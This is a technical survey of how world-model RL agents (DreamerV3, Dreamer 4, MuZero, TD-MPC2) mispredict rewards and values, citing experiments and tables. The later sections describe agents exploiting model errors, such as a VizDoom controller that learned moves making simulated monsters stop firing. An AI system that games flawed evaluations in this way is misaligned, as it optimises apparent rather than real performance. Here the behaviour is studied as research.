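In a simulated walking task, there was no notable reward error for the first 500 steps. Gravity was then increased by 50%, the walker fell to its knees, and the reward error rose clearly. The error also rose sharply when the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow was tripled mid-task. So in familiar conditions with frequent rewards, DreamerV3's imagined rewards can be accurate over the 16 steps that its actor trains on.

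The results were less clear for a quadcopter that earned small rewards for approaching a waypoint and a large one for reaching it. When something pushed the drone off course, the reward error rose slightly in simulation and fell slightly in the real world. Domberg and Schildbach attribute this to how far the drone was from the waypoint when it was pushed.

The measure also has the timing problem that Lee and colleagues described. If the head misses a reward of 1 within the 16 steps, the error is 0.0625, but if it predicts the reward one step late, the error is 0.125. A head that misses all the large, rare rewards could therefore score better than one that predicts them slightly late.

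A monitor can also look for unreliable reward predictions before the true reward is known, by checking where several models disagree. In *DreamerV3-XP*, Bierling (2025) trained an ensemble of world models and used the disagreement between their reward predictions as a bonus for exploration. Disagreement stays low, however, when all the models miss the same reward.

### Dreamer 4's reward head

Dreamer 4 changed several things that Lee and colleagues had tested. Its reward head predicts the rewards of several future steps as well as the current one. For Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues also drew half of the training data from sequences in which the player accomplished one of the tasks, much like the oversampling in RoboDesk.

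Oversampling reduces missed rewards but can add false positives. Suppose a scene leads to a reward one time in ten, and oversampling multiplies the ratio of rewarded to unrewarded cases by ten. A reward head that can't tell the cases apart will learn a 53% chance of reward (10 in 19) instead of 10%. Hafner and colleagues avoided a similar problem in the dynamics model by training it only on the unfiltered half of the data, so that it would not generate overly optimistic futures, but they trained the reward head on both halves.

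Errors in this head are also harder to correct because Dreamer 4 gathered no new experience in Minecraft. Its policy update depends only on whether an imagined return was better or worse than expected, so a small false reward can affect the policy as much as a large one.

Dreamer 4 reached an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. These rates depend on the dynamics, the policy, and the reward and value heads, so they can't show how accurate the reward head is. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes an independent reproduction of Dreamer 4 that tested reward training. One copy of the world model trained further with a reward head, whose gradients also updated the dynamics, and another trained for the same time without one. The results did not differ significantly, which suggests that reward training neither harmed nor improved the world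 model, but the comparison doesn't show how well the head predicts rewards.

### New policies in old world models

A good score doesn't show that an agent's imagined rewards are reliable for other behaviour. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents, including DreamerV3, DIAMOND and Simulus. They froze each agent's world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it and tested that policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

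| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

For DreamerV3, the new policy also scored lower in 23 of 26 Atari games. It tied in two games and did better in one.

Lu and colleagues did not compare predicted with received rewards, so the drop could come from the reward head, the dynamics or the training of the new policy. The visible errors were in the dynamics. When a separately trained player controlled the paddle inside the frozen models, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason. Rollouts under each agent's original policy looked consistent, so a reward plot from the agent's own episodes could also look good.

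Lu and colleagues also tested whether the agents depend on continual corrections from new data. They extended training by 50%, with the policy still learning and the world model either updating or frozen. DreamerV3 scored 1.0 when the world model kept updating and between −19 and −21 when it was frozen. Simulus did no worse with a frozen model, so the dependence varies between agents. Each result comes from a single training run.

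## Experiments on MuZero's predictions for unfamiliar actions and states

Lu and colleagues trained new policies inside frozen world models of Pong, but couldn't tell from the policies' low scores in the real game which predictions had failed. For MuZero, He and colleagues measured the failure more directly by comparing predicted and real rewards for actions that the agent rarely takes.

MuZero may have to predict something unfamiliar for three reasons. The action may be unfamiliar, as when a Breakout agent has seen a certain screen many times but has almost never moved the paddle away from the ball there. The observation may be unfamiliar, such as a maze the agent never saw in training. Or the dynamics function may run for more steps than in training, even if every action is familiar. These often occur together, because an unusual action leads to unusual latent states a few steps later.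 Most experiments also change more than one at once.

### The agents and the error measure

He et al. (2023, revised 2024) used three games without randomness: Cart Pole, a version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Atari Breakout. They trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved each agent's weights at several points during training. To compute the training loss, they unrolled the model for 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout.

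To measure an error, they took a real state and a sequence of *h* actions. The true game gives the rewards *r* that the sequence earns. The learned model encodes the state, unrolls along the same actions and predicts rewards $\hat r$. The *value prediction error* is the gap between the two discounted totals:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Despite its name, this measure does not use the value head. It sums the reward head's outputs on unrolled states, so it tests the reward head and the dynamics function together. Predicting a reward one step late, as with the mistimed points in Pong, barely changes the sum, while missing a reward changes it by almost the full amount of that reward.

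To measure the error for a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the differences over the action sequences the policy would produce, then took the absolute value. Overestimates on some sequences can therefore cancel underestimates on others, so the error for a policy may be smaller than the typical error for a single sequence.

### Errors on the agent's own behaviour

He and colleagues first tested the model on the policy that collected its data, for which it should be most accurate. They sampled states from the agent's own play and tested predictions no further ahead than the model had been unrolled in training. In all three games, errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew as the horizon lengthened.

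He et al. conclude that MuZero's model isn't fully value equivalent even for its own behaviour policy. The growth in error with horizon is the more informative finding, because it happened at depths the training loss covers, along actions the agent does take.

The errors shrank towards the end of training, possibly because the policy had stabilized. But an agent visits different states at different stages of training, so errors from different stages aren't strictly comparable.

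### Errors on unlikely actions

From each sampled state, He and colleagues then enumerated every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole, which has two actions, and of 4 actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout, which have four. This gave 256 sequences per state in each game. For each sequence they computed the value prediction error and the probability that the behaviour policy would produce it. If the policy gives each action in a four-step sequence a probability of 0.9, the sequence has a probability of 0.66. If one of those actions has a probability of 0.02 instead, the sequence's probability drops to 0.015.

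He and colleagues ranked the sequences in each state from least to most likely and averaged the results over states and agents. The less likely a sequence was, the larger its error. This held in all three games and throughout training, and the trend seemed clearer in agents that had trained for longer. They suggest that these agents' policies had become more deterministic, which would also make their recent data less varied.

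This is the cleanest of the tests because the starting states came from the agent's own play and no sequence was longer than the training unroll, which leaves the unfamiliar actions as the main cause of the trend. Part of the trend could still come from the rewards themselves, which may vary more after unlikely actions and so be harder to predict. In Lunar Lander, for example, a crash loses the agent 100 points, and a competent agent's usual actions seldom lead to one.

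### Early models and later policies

No sensible player would choose most of those 256 sequences, and an agent can be wrong about them without much harm. A planner needs its model to be right about policies better than the current one. He et al. therefore used the model saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's behaviour policy from another point.

At each stage of training, the model was most accurate for the policy from that stage. Early models made large errors when evaluating later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An early Lunar Lander model therefore could not reliably evaluate the policy the agent would eventually learn, and searching deeper in the model would not help the agent find that policy.

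The pattern was weaker in Breakout. He et al. suspect that five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When they repeated the test in all three games with a horizon of 50 steps, the errors became much larger and the mismatch between models and policies from different stages became more pronounced. But 50 steps is 5 to 10 times the training unroll length, so these errors reflect both unfamiliar actions and deep unrolling.

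### Planning with the learned model and with the true game

He et al. next tested how much these errors limit planning. They ran the tree search of trained agents with either the learned model or the true game, and with either the agent's policy prior or a uniform prior that gives every action the same probability. They call planning with the uniform prior "free search". They also replaced the value head's prediction for each newly added node with the sum of rewards from playing random actions in the model, up to a fixed planning horizon.

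| Game | Unroll in training | Planning horizon | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 10 | 16 | Works to some degree, far below the true game | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 128 | Fails completely | Beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | 5 | 32 | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but does not beat the prior alone |

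Even with the policy prior, planning in the learned model gained much less than planning in the true game. He et al. take this as clear evidence that model error limits how much MuZero can improve its policy by planning.

Free search may have failed for more than one reason. In Lunar Lander it searched up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained to predict 10, and in Breakout up to 32 steps with a model trained to predict 5. It partly worked only in Cart Pole, where the planning horizon was close to the training depth. Each simulation also ended in random play, mostly with actions the agent would not take. Ordinary MuZero avoids much of this because it uses the value head's estimate as soon as the search reaches a new node.

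He and colleagues' Breakout agents played substantially better with search than by sampling from the prior when the search used the value head, but search didn't beat the prior without it. The two comparisons differ in other ways, such as the limited horizon, but they suggest that the search gained more from the value head than from the rewards predicted along the way.

### How the policy prior keeps the search on familiar ground

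In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the policy prior with a uniform one hurt search in the learned model more than search in the true game, and running more simulations didn't quickly undo the harm. If the prior only saved time by pointing the search to good actions, a longer search should have made up for its absence. He et al. therefore proposed that the prior also steers the search away from actions for which the model is inaccurate.

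They checked this in Cart Pole with agents that had completed 2,000 of their 100,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search's visits stayed closer to that prior's probabilities, and the simulated paths had smaller value prediction errors than with the uniform prior, which made the search range more widely. This directly supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from a single game early in training.

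The effect follows from how MuZero learns. The agent chooses its moves from the search's visit counts, and the model trains on the data those moves produce. The prior trains on the same visit counts, so it roughly favours the actions for which the model has the most data, although nothing in MuZero estimates the model's accuracy.

Under MuZero's search formula, the prior strongly restricts which actions the search tries. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 0.1% has an exploration bonus of less than 0.01, on a scale where average returns run from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior over four actions, the bonus would be 2.2 and the search would try the action almost at once.

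The restriction can also preserve mistakes. If the model undervalues a good action, the search visits it less, its prior falls, and the agent collects less of the data that would correct the model. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the tree, so it sometimes tries unlikely first moves. It adds no noise deeper in the tree.

An agent can play well even when its reward and value heads make badly wrong predictions about the actions it rejects. Suppose a Lunar Lander agent doesn't fire its left engine, and the heads predict a low return for firing it. That prediction may not be why the agent avoids the engine, since the prior might have kept the search away from it whatever the heads predicted. The prediction may also be wrong, because the model has little data on that action. A researcher can guard against misreading the prediction by recording the prior's probability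 for each action along with it, and by testing a few unlikely actions in the real environment.

### What search contributes to MuZero

Because the policy prior can play well on its own, the reward and value heads may affect a finished agent's moves less than they affected its training. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured this difference on eight tasks, using versions of MuZero that used search for only some of its usual purposes. One version used the full search only to compute training targets. Another used it only to choose moves during training, and computed its targets by looking one step ahead. A third used it for both, but played from the policy prior alone when tested.

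The table gives median scores, where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 is the full MuZero, which also searches when tested.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Both, but no search when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
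| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a small Pacman with changing mazes) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go, 9 by 9 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A minimal version, which used a one-step model and chose moves without search, had a median of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. Searching at test time made a large difference only in Acrobot and Go. In Go, the agent beat the program Pachi in 72% of games with search and 40% without.

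The search didn't have to be deep either. Agents whose trees went only two steps deep during training reached reasonable scores even in Sokoban and Go, and in most tasks the depth made little difference. In those tasks, the agent's behaviour depended mostly on head outputs within a step or two of a real observation, where He and colleagues found the errors to be small. A large error 20 steps deep may therefore have had little influence on how the agent learned to play.

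Extra search at test time did not reliably improve scores. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, compared with 50 or fewer during training on these tasks. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman and showed no clear change in the other tasks. The median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the ordinary agent's. Guei and colleagues later found the same decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

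Replacing the learned model with the true simulator helped in most tasks, but the median gain was only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the simulator more than doubled the score at 625 simulations. Part of that gain was unfair, because the simulator contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

### What happens when search ignores the prior

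Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior, rated each action by the highest value found below it instead of the average, and chose the highest-rated action. Scores fell sharply with any amount of this search.

Performance collapsed even when the search used the true simulator, which gives exact rewards and transitions, so that the value head was the only learned part the search relied on. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one that leads to the highest predicted value. The agent that did this played much worse than the policy prior alone.

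Hamrick and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between the policy and value heads. Large value errors are more likely for actions to which the prior gives a low probability, and breadth-first search examines all of these actions. It ignores the prior, as did the free search that He and colleagues tested. Free search also removed the value head, and it failed because of the reward predictions and the dynamics. Breadth-first search used the true simulator in place of the learned rewards and dynamics, and failed because of the value head.

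The value errors may not have to be large, however. Hamrick and colleagues inferred them from the agent's play rather than measuring them. Their Sokoban agent used a discount of 0.99, so taking a pointless step and then reversing it lowers the discounted value of later rewards by only about 2%. A value head with errors of a few percent could rank the five actions in the wrong order while still estimating the position's overall value well. The collapse also reflects the switch from averages to maxima, because errors that partly cancel in an average don't cancel when the search keeps only the highest estimate.

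A value head can thus be accurate enough for MuZero, where the prior has already narrowed down the choice, but useless for comparing all the available actions. Reading the value after each possible action and treating the results as the agent's ranking amounts to a one-step breadth-first search.

### New mazes and new levels

Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator, and the others had a hand-made layout similar to Ms. Pacman's.

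With the learned model, search improved scores on new mazes very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that scores fell sharply. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score was −0.54, both for mazes from the same generator as the training mazes and for the hand-made layout. With the true simulator, the correlation was positive, at 0.25 for the generated mazes and 0.33 for the hand-made layout. The simulator helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes.

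Even so, agents using the simulator levelled off far below agents trained directly on the test mazes, and their scores also began to fall at 3,125 simulations. A perfect model couldn't compensate for a value head and a prior that had not learned enough about new mazes. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning alone isn't enough for strong generalization.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate their own levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames and then played new levels. MuZero was compared with an agent that had the same code, network design and replay method but learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly.

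| Agent | Mean score on new levels (0 = minimum, 1 = maximum) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a five-step model, without planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to recognize which future frames follow from the current one | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own later latent states | 0.64 |

Learning a model without using it to plan accounted for about two thirds of MuZero's advantage over Q-learning. This fits a suggestion by He and colleagues that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving its networks a better internal representation of the game, and less by supporting planning.

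The three extra losses greatly improved MuZero's scores on new levels when it had trained on 100 or more levels, but made almost no difference when it had trained on 10. Training scores did not fully predict how agents would handle unfamiliar observations. Among agents that had scored equally well in training, those with an extra loss usually did better on new levels.

To see what the losses changed, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on an ordinary MuZero without letting it affect the agent. In the game Chaser, the decoded image showed the character in the right position at the current step, but the position was imprecise five steps ahead. A MuZero trained with the reconstruction loss tracked the character's position over several steps. The ordinary MuZero's imprecision is surprising if a value-equivalent model retains whatever the task requires, since the character's position affects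 the score. Anand and colleagues suggest that in varied environments, rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task.

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) studies the related problem of an AlphaZero agent whose environment has changed since its policy and value network was trained. They report that a combination of simple changes to the standard method significantly improves performance, even with little planning. AlphaZero doesn't learn its model, so the paper covers the policy prior and value predictions, but not reward predictions or learned dynamics.

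### New reward functions

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where the arm and the way it moves stay the same but the goal changes. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on those tasks and 26.5% on new ones. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 77.2% and 17.7%. Q-learning did worse on the new tasks, succeeding in 6.8% of attempts after training on 10 tasks and 10.8% after 45. The reconstruction loss made no clear difference.

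A changed reward function is harder for the reward head to handle than an unfamiliar screen. The head has learned which situations gave rewards in the training tasks, and when the goal changes, the same situation can have a different correct reward. The weights can't supply the new reward, so the agent could infer it only from recent experience, of which this version of MuZero received 15 frames. The reward head's output on a new task is therefore best understood as a prediction about the old tasks.

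Anand and colleagues offer other possible reasons for the weak transfer. The training data covered mainly situations that matter for the training tasks, and the model may have learned to represent mostly the features relevant to those tasks. They add that discovering the new reward may be the bottleneck, however good the model is.

### Which predictions researchers have checked

An agent's scores on new levels don't show how accurate its reward and value heads are there, because scores also depend on the policy prior. Hamrick et al. and Anand et al. measured how well agents played, but neither group compared predicted reward with received reward on new levels.

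| What is unfamiliar | Reward predictions | Value head |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | He and colleagues compared them with real rewards, over 4 to 8 steps in three games | Hamrick and colleagues inferred errors from the collapse of breadth-first search |
| Observations | Guei and colleagues compared them with real rewards on games from early in training; on new levels, only scores | Guei and colleagues checked its consistency on games from early in training; on new levels, only scores |
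| Depth of unrolling | Guei and colleagues compared them with real rewards over whole games; He and colleagues did so over 50 steps, with changed policies | Guei and colleagues checked its consistency over whole games, and its accuracy past the end of Gomoku games |

Experiments have tested reward predictions for unfamiliar actions in familiar states the most, and the value head's predictions on new levels the least. Guei and colleagues used games from early in training, but these only partly substitute for new levels, because the agent had once played in such positions and its networks had trained on them.

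A researcher could separate the causes of prediction error with a simulator that can save and restore its state. Starting from states on both training levels and new levels, the researcher would play likely and unlikely actions and compare predicted and real rewards after one step and after twenty. The researcher would also let the agent finish the game and compare the value head's prediction with the actual return. Comparing errors across these conditions would show how much each kind of novelty adds.

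These findings come mostly from small agents or research versions of MuZero. He and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to agents with extra losses, such as EfficientZero, a later variant. They expect that losses based on reconstruction or consistent latent states could help models generalize better when data are scarce, and the Procgen scores are consistent with this.

### Uncertainty estimates inside the search

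An inspector can't check every imagined reward against a real one, so an estimate of how much to trust each prediction would be useful. The policy prior gives only a rough indication. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds to the search an explicit estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data rather than from chance in the game.

Their method gives every predicted reward a variance $\mathbb V[\hat r]$ and every value prediction a variance $\mathbb V[\hat v]$. A simulation of *T* steps carries both up the tree along with its return, whose variance is

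$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathbb V[\hat r_j]+\gamma^{2T}\,\mathbb V[\hat v_T]$$

The three-step simulation from the first section had a discount of 0.9 and a predicted return of 3.726. If each reward prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the value prediction has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the return is 0.025 + 0.531 = 0.556. Its standard deviation is then about 0.75, and the value prediction contributes 96% of the variance.

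The formula assumes that the errors along the path are independent, which is doubtful when one network makes all the reward predictions. Oren and colleagues therefore also give a safer bound, the sum of the discounted standard deviations, which is 1.0 in the example.

Oren and colleagues also combine simulations cautiously. They average the simulations' standard deviations instead of assuming that value errors cancel out during the search, because all the simulations use the same networks and may share errors. For 25 simulations whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.75, this gives a standard deviation of 0.75 for the average value. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.15.

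The search then replaces the average return *q* with $q+\beta\sigma$, where σ is the estimated standard deviation and β is a setting. Suppose that the return of 3.726 belongs to an unfamiliar action, while a familiar action has a predicted return of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In ordinary search (β = 0), the unfamiliar action scores higher. With β = 1 its lead grows, with scores of 4.47 for the unfamiliar action and 3.4 for the familiar one. With β = −1 the familiar action scores higher, at 3.2 against 2.98.

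Oren and colleagues tested only positive values of β, which make the agent explore. One of their tests was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, either left or right, and only one sequence of moves reaches the goal. The table shows results for MuZero on a 40 by 40 grid, with novelty measured by visit counts.

| Agent | Runs that found the goal | Average steps until they did |
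|---|---|---|
| MuZero with epistemic search | 100% of 23 | 14,339 |
| MuZero that uses uncertainty to choose moves, but not within the search | 57% of 21 | 29,945 |
| Ordinary MuZero | 0% of 20 | – |

Passing the uncertainty up the tree therefore made it more useful for exploration, even with a learned model. In a test of an AlphaZero-type agent that had the true transitions, the search's uncertainty estimates also matched the unvisited parts of the grid more consistently than single predictions did.

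The experiments are less useful for identifying wrong predictions. They show that the estimates lead the agent to states it hasn't visited, but not that higher estimates correspond to larger reward or value errors. A reward head can be wrong about a state the agent has visited a thousand times, for instance because the latent state omits something relevant, and a novelty measure will then be low. Exact counts are also impractical in large environments. The paper's alternative is *random network distillation*, which trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and treats large copying errors as a sign that an input is new.

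With learned dynamics, a wrong imagined transition also distorts the uncertainty estimates for every step after it. Oren and colleagues propose treating every prediction after the first unfamiliar transition as maximally uncertain. They found that MuZero could explore Deep Sea without this rule as long as it had a reliable measure of novelty.

Negative values of β, which would steer the search away from unfamiliar actions, have only been proposed. The policy prior already does this as a side effect of training. A search with negative β would have to detect unfamiliar situations from MuZero's latent states, but the training loss does not push the encoder to distinguish two situations that have the same rewards, values and policies. If the encoder maps a new situation to the same latent state as a familiar one, the uncertainty estimate will be low, and the search will rely on the prediction.

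## Planners and policies that exploit prediction errors

Errors in reward and value predictions do little harm unless the agent acts on them. Planners look for action sequences with a high predicted return, which some sequences have only because the model is wrong about them. Model exploitation means preferring behaviour that looks good because of such errors to behaviour that is better in the real environment. MuZero can do this at any move. In Dreamer it happens during training, when the actor learns behaviour that scores well in imagined rollouts.

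### Why choosing the best prediction finds errors

Suppose an agent has ten actions, each with a true value of 0. Its model predicts each value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which averages about 1.54, and then receives 0. This overestimate grows with the number of actions.

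| Actions compared | Average highest prediction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Here the agent overestimates its reward but loses nothing, because all the actions are equally good. It can lose reward when the model predicts some actions more accurately than others. Suppose one familiar action is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly, while nine unfamiliar actions are worth 0 and have the same random errors as before. In about 79% of cases, at least one of the nine has a prediction above 1, so the agent picks an action worth 0 instead of the one worth 1.

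Real errors are rarely independent, and the example describes only the part of the error that differs between options. Training Dreamer's actor has a similar effect, although the actor doesn't compare a list of actions. The training also reinforces actions whose imagined return was high only because of a prediction error.

### Where an inflated return comes from

A planner that looks *H* steps ahead predicts a return with two parts:

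$$\hat G=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat r_h+\gamma^H\,\hat v_H$$

The predicted return of an imagined rollout can be too high for three reasons. The reward head may predict a reward that the environment would not give, as it did in Crafter. The dynamics model may predict an impossible state, or a real one that the agent couldn't reach with those actions, and the reward head may predict a high reward there. Or the value head may overestimate the value of the last state in the rollout.

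A dynamics error is easy to mistake for a reward error. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which an imagined path reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while the real path takes 7. If the reward at the goal is 1 and the discount is 0.9, the model predicts a return of 0.81 for the impossible path and 0.53 for the real one, so the agent walks into the wall. Retraining the reward head would not help, because it already predicts the goal's reward correctly.

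### VizDoom: monsters that never fire

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported the best-known case in *World Models*. They used the VizDoom game Take Cover, in which monsters shoot fireballs and the agent earns a point for every time step it survives. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model and tested it in the real game. A *temperature* setting controlled how random the model's predictions were.

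| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters did not shoot, so the controller survived almost to the 2,100-step limit inside the model. In the real game, it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. In other runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

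The error was in the predicted dynamics. This agent had no reward head, since its score was the number of steps until the predicted death, and the model correctly predicted survival in a room without fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber also pointed out that the controller could read the model's hidden state, which gave it access to the inner workings of the simulated game. Dreamer's actor reads its world model's latent state too.

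Randomness helped because a trick that depends on one particular prediction stops working when the predictions vary. But the score in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so only tests in the real game showed which setting was best.

### Values learned from impossible states

Impossible states can also mislead an agent that doesn't plan at decision time. In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) studied Dyna, an older design in which the agent updates its value function with transitions generated by a model. They hypothesized that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states misleads the agent, because some simulated states can't occur. They compared three Dyna variants that make such updates with one that doesn't, and the results supported the hypothesis.

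For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 1, but one time in ten the model predicts an impossible state that the value function happens to value at 20. Ignoring the discount, the average target for the action is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. The agent never visits the impossible state, so no experience corrects the 20. The error starts in the dynamics model but ends up in the value of a real state, where an inspector would probably blame the value head.

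Dreamer's critic can have the same problem, because its targets for replayed states include its own value estimates for imagined states. The 2025 version's loss on real rewards helps counter these errors.

### Inflated values in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 (Hansen and colleagues, 2024) controls simulated robots by *model predictive control*, which means it plans a few steps ahead, takes the first action and then plans again. At each step it samples 512 action sequences of three steps each, scores them with a reward head and a value head, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It repeats this at least six times, so choosing one action takes at least 9,216 evaluations of the world model. A policy network generates some of the sequences and supplies the action at which the value head is evaluated at the end of each rollout.

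*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's predicted values with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Dimensions of an action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

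An overestimate of 2,159% means that the agent predicts about 226 where the true value is 10. The error came from the value head. The comparison uses the states in which episodes start, so it doesn't involve unrolling the dynamics function, and the head's training targets contain real rewards and real next states.

Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between two policies. The planner chooses the actions that go into the replay buffer, but the value head learns to evaluate the policy network. If the head overrates an action that only the policy network would take, the agent rarely tries that action, so the error persists.

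Planning can delay the correction of an overestimated value. In one example, a graph has six states, two of which end the episode. The planner looks one step ahead and overestimates the value of one of the endings. When it starts on the left side of the graph, it finds the ending with a reward of 10 and never visits the overestimated one, so the error remains. When it starts on the right side, this error leads it to the worse ending. A greedy agent without lookahead would have gone straight to the overestimated ending and corrected its value.

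The theory in the same paper is weaker than the measurements. One theorem shows that planning reduces the agent's dependence on accurate values to at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ times that of a greedy policy. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why TD-MPC2 does well on some tasks despite its inflated values, but with three-step plans ($H=3$) and a discount of $\gamma=0.99$, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. TD-MPC2 more likely does well because many of the errors are similar for all the action sequences the planner compares. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the performance gap between the planner and the policy network, and this limit can grow during training. Lin and colleagues conclude that a large gap is to be expected, but an upper limit only shows how large the gap could be.

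Lin and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the policy network's loss that rewards it for choosing actions the planner has taken, in fewer than ten new lines of code. On 14 humanoid tasks, average return more than doubled compared with TD-MPC2, and the overestimates shrank greatly on all four tasks in the table. On seven easier tasks, the average gain was slight and came mostly from the dog tasks. A variant that only imitated the planner, without using the value head to improve the policy, did almost as well on the two tasks they tried it on. Keeping to familiar actions therefore seems to matter more than the exact form of the loss.

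### Later measurements of the same problem

The measured size of a value error depends on which policy's return the prediction is compared with. Lin and colleagues used the policy network's return. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares predictions with the return of the policy that acts, which in TD-MPC2 is the planner. MR.Q normally acts from its policy network, and adding a planner caused overestimation in nearly every environment and lowered its scores. By this measure, TD-MPC2 overestimated much less than MR.Q did with a planner. TD-MPC2's overestimates were still high in five environments, including Ant, Hopper and Humanoid, and in all five its policy network performed better without the planner.

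Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, repeated Lin and colleagues' 2025 measurement on another difficult task, making a simulated dog run. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end, and the gap was smaller than in the earlier study. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the mechanism may be more complicated than a systematic overestimate.

They also trained TD-MPC2 without its planner and then used its value heads to evaluate a much stronger policy. The heads predicted roughly the same low value for every episode, although their errors on the agent's own behaviour were small. He and colleagues found a similar failure when early MuZero models evaluated later policies. Such errors could lead an agent to overlook good behaviour because its predicted value is too low, and comparing predictions with outcomes in the agent's own episodes would not reveal them.

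Several follow-ups try to bring the two policies closer together. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC, 2025) trains the policy network to imitate the planner, so that the value at the end of a plan no longer comes from a much weaker policy. In Spieler and Behnke's tests on the running dog, BMPC had smaller value errors than TD-MPC2 and trained more stably. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) treats TD-MPC2 and BMPC as one method with different settings for how strongly the policy has to stay near the planner. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) also changes the value targets, which use the rewards that the planner's own actions earned and take rewards from the learned model only beyond the end of the stored sequence.

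### A case with small gaps

Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC takes five action sequences from a policy network, uses the model's gradients to adjust each one to raise its predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. In a version built on the original Dreamer, they compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum. They describe the differences over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, as "quite small". They infer that the policy may not be exploiting the model, and suggest that Dream-MPC's short rollouts and constant replanning help.

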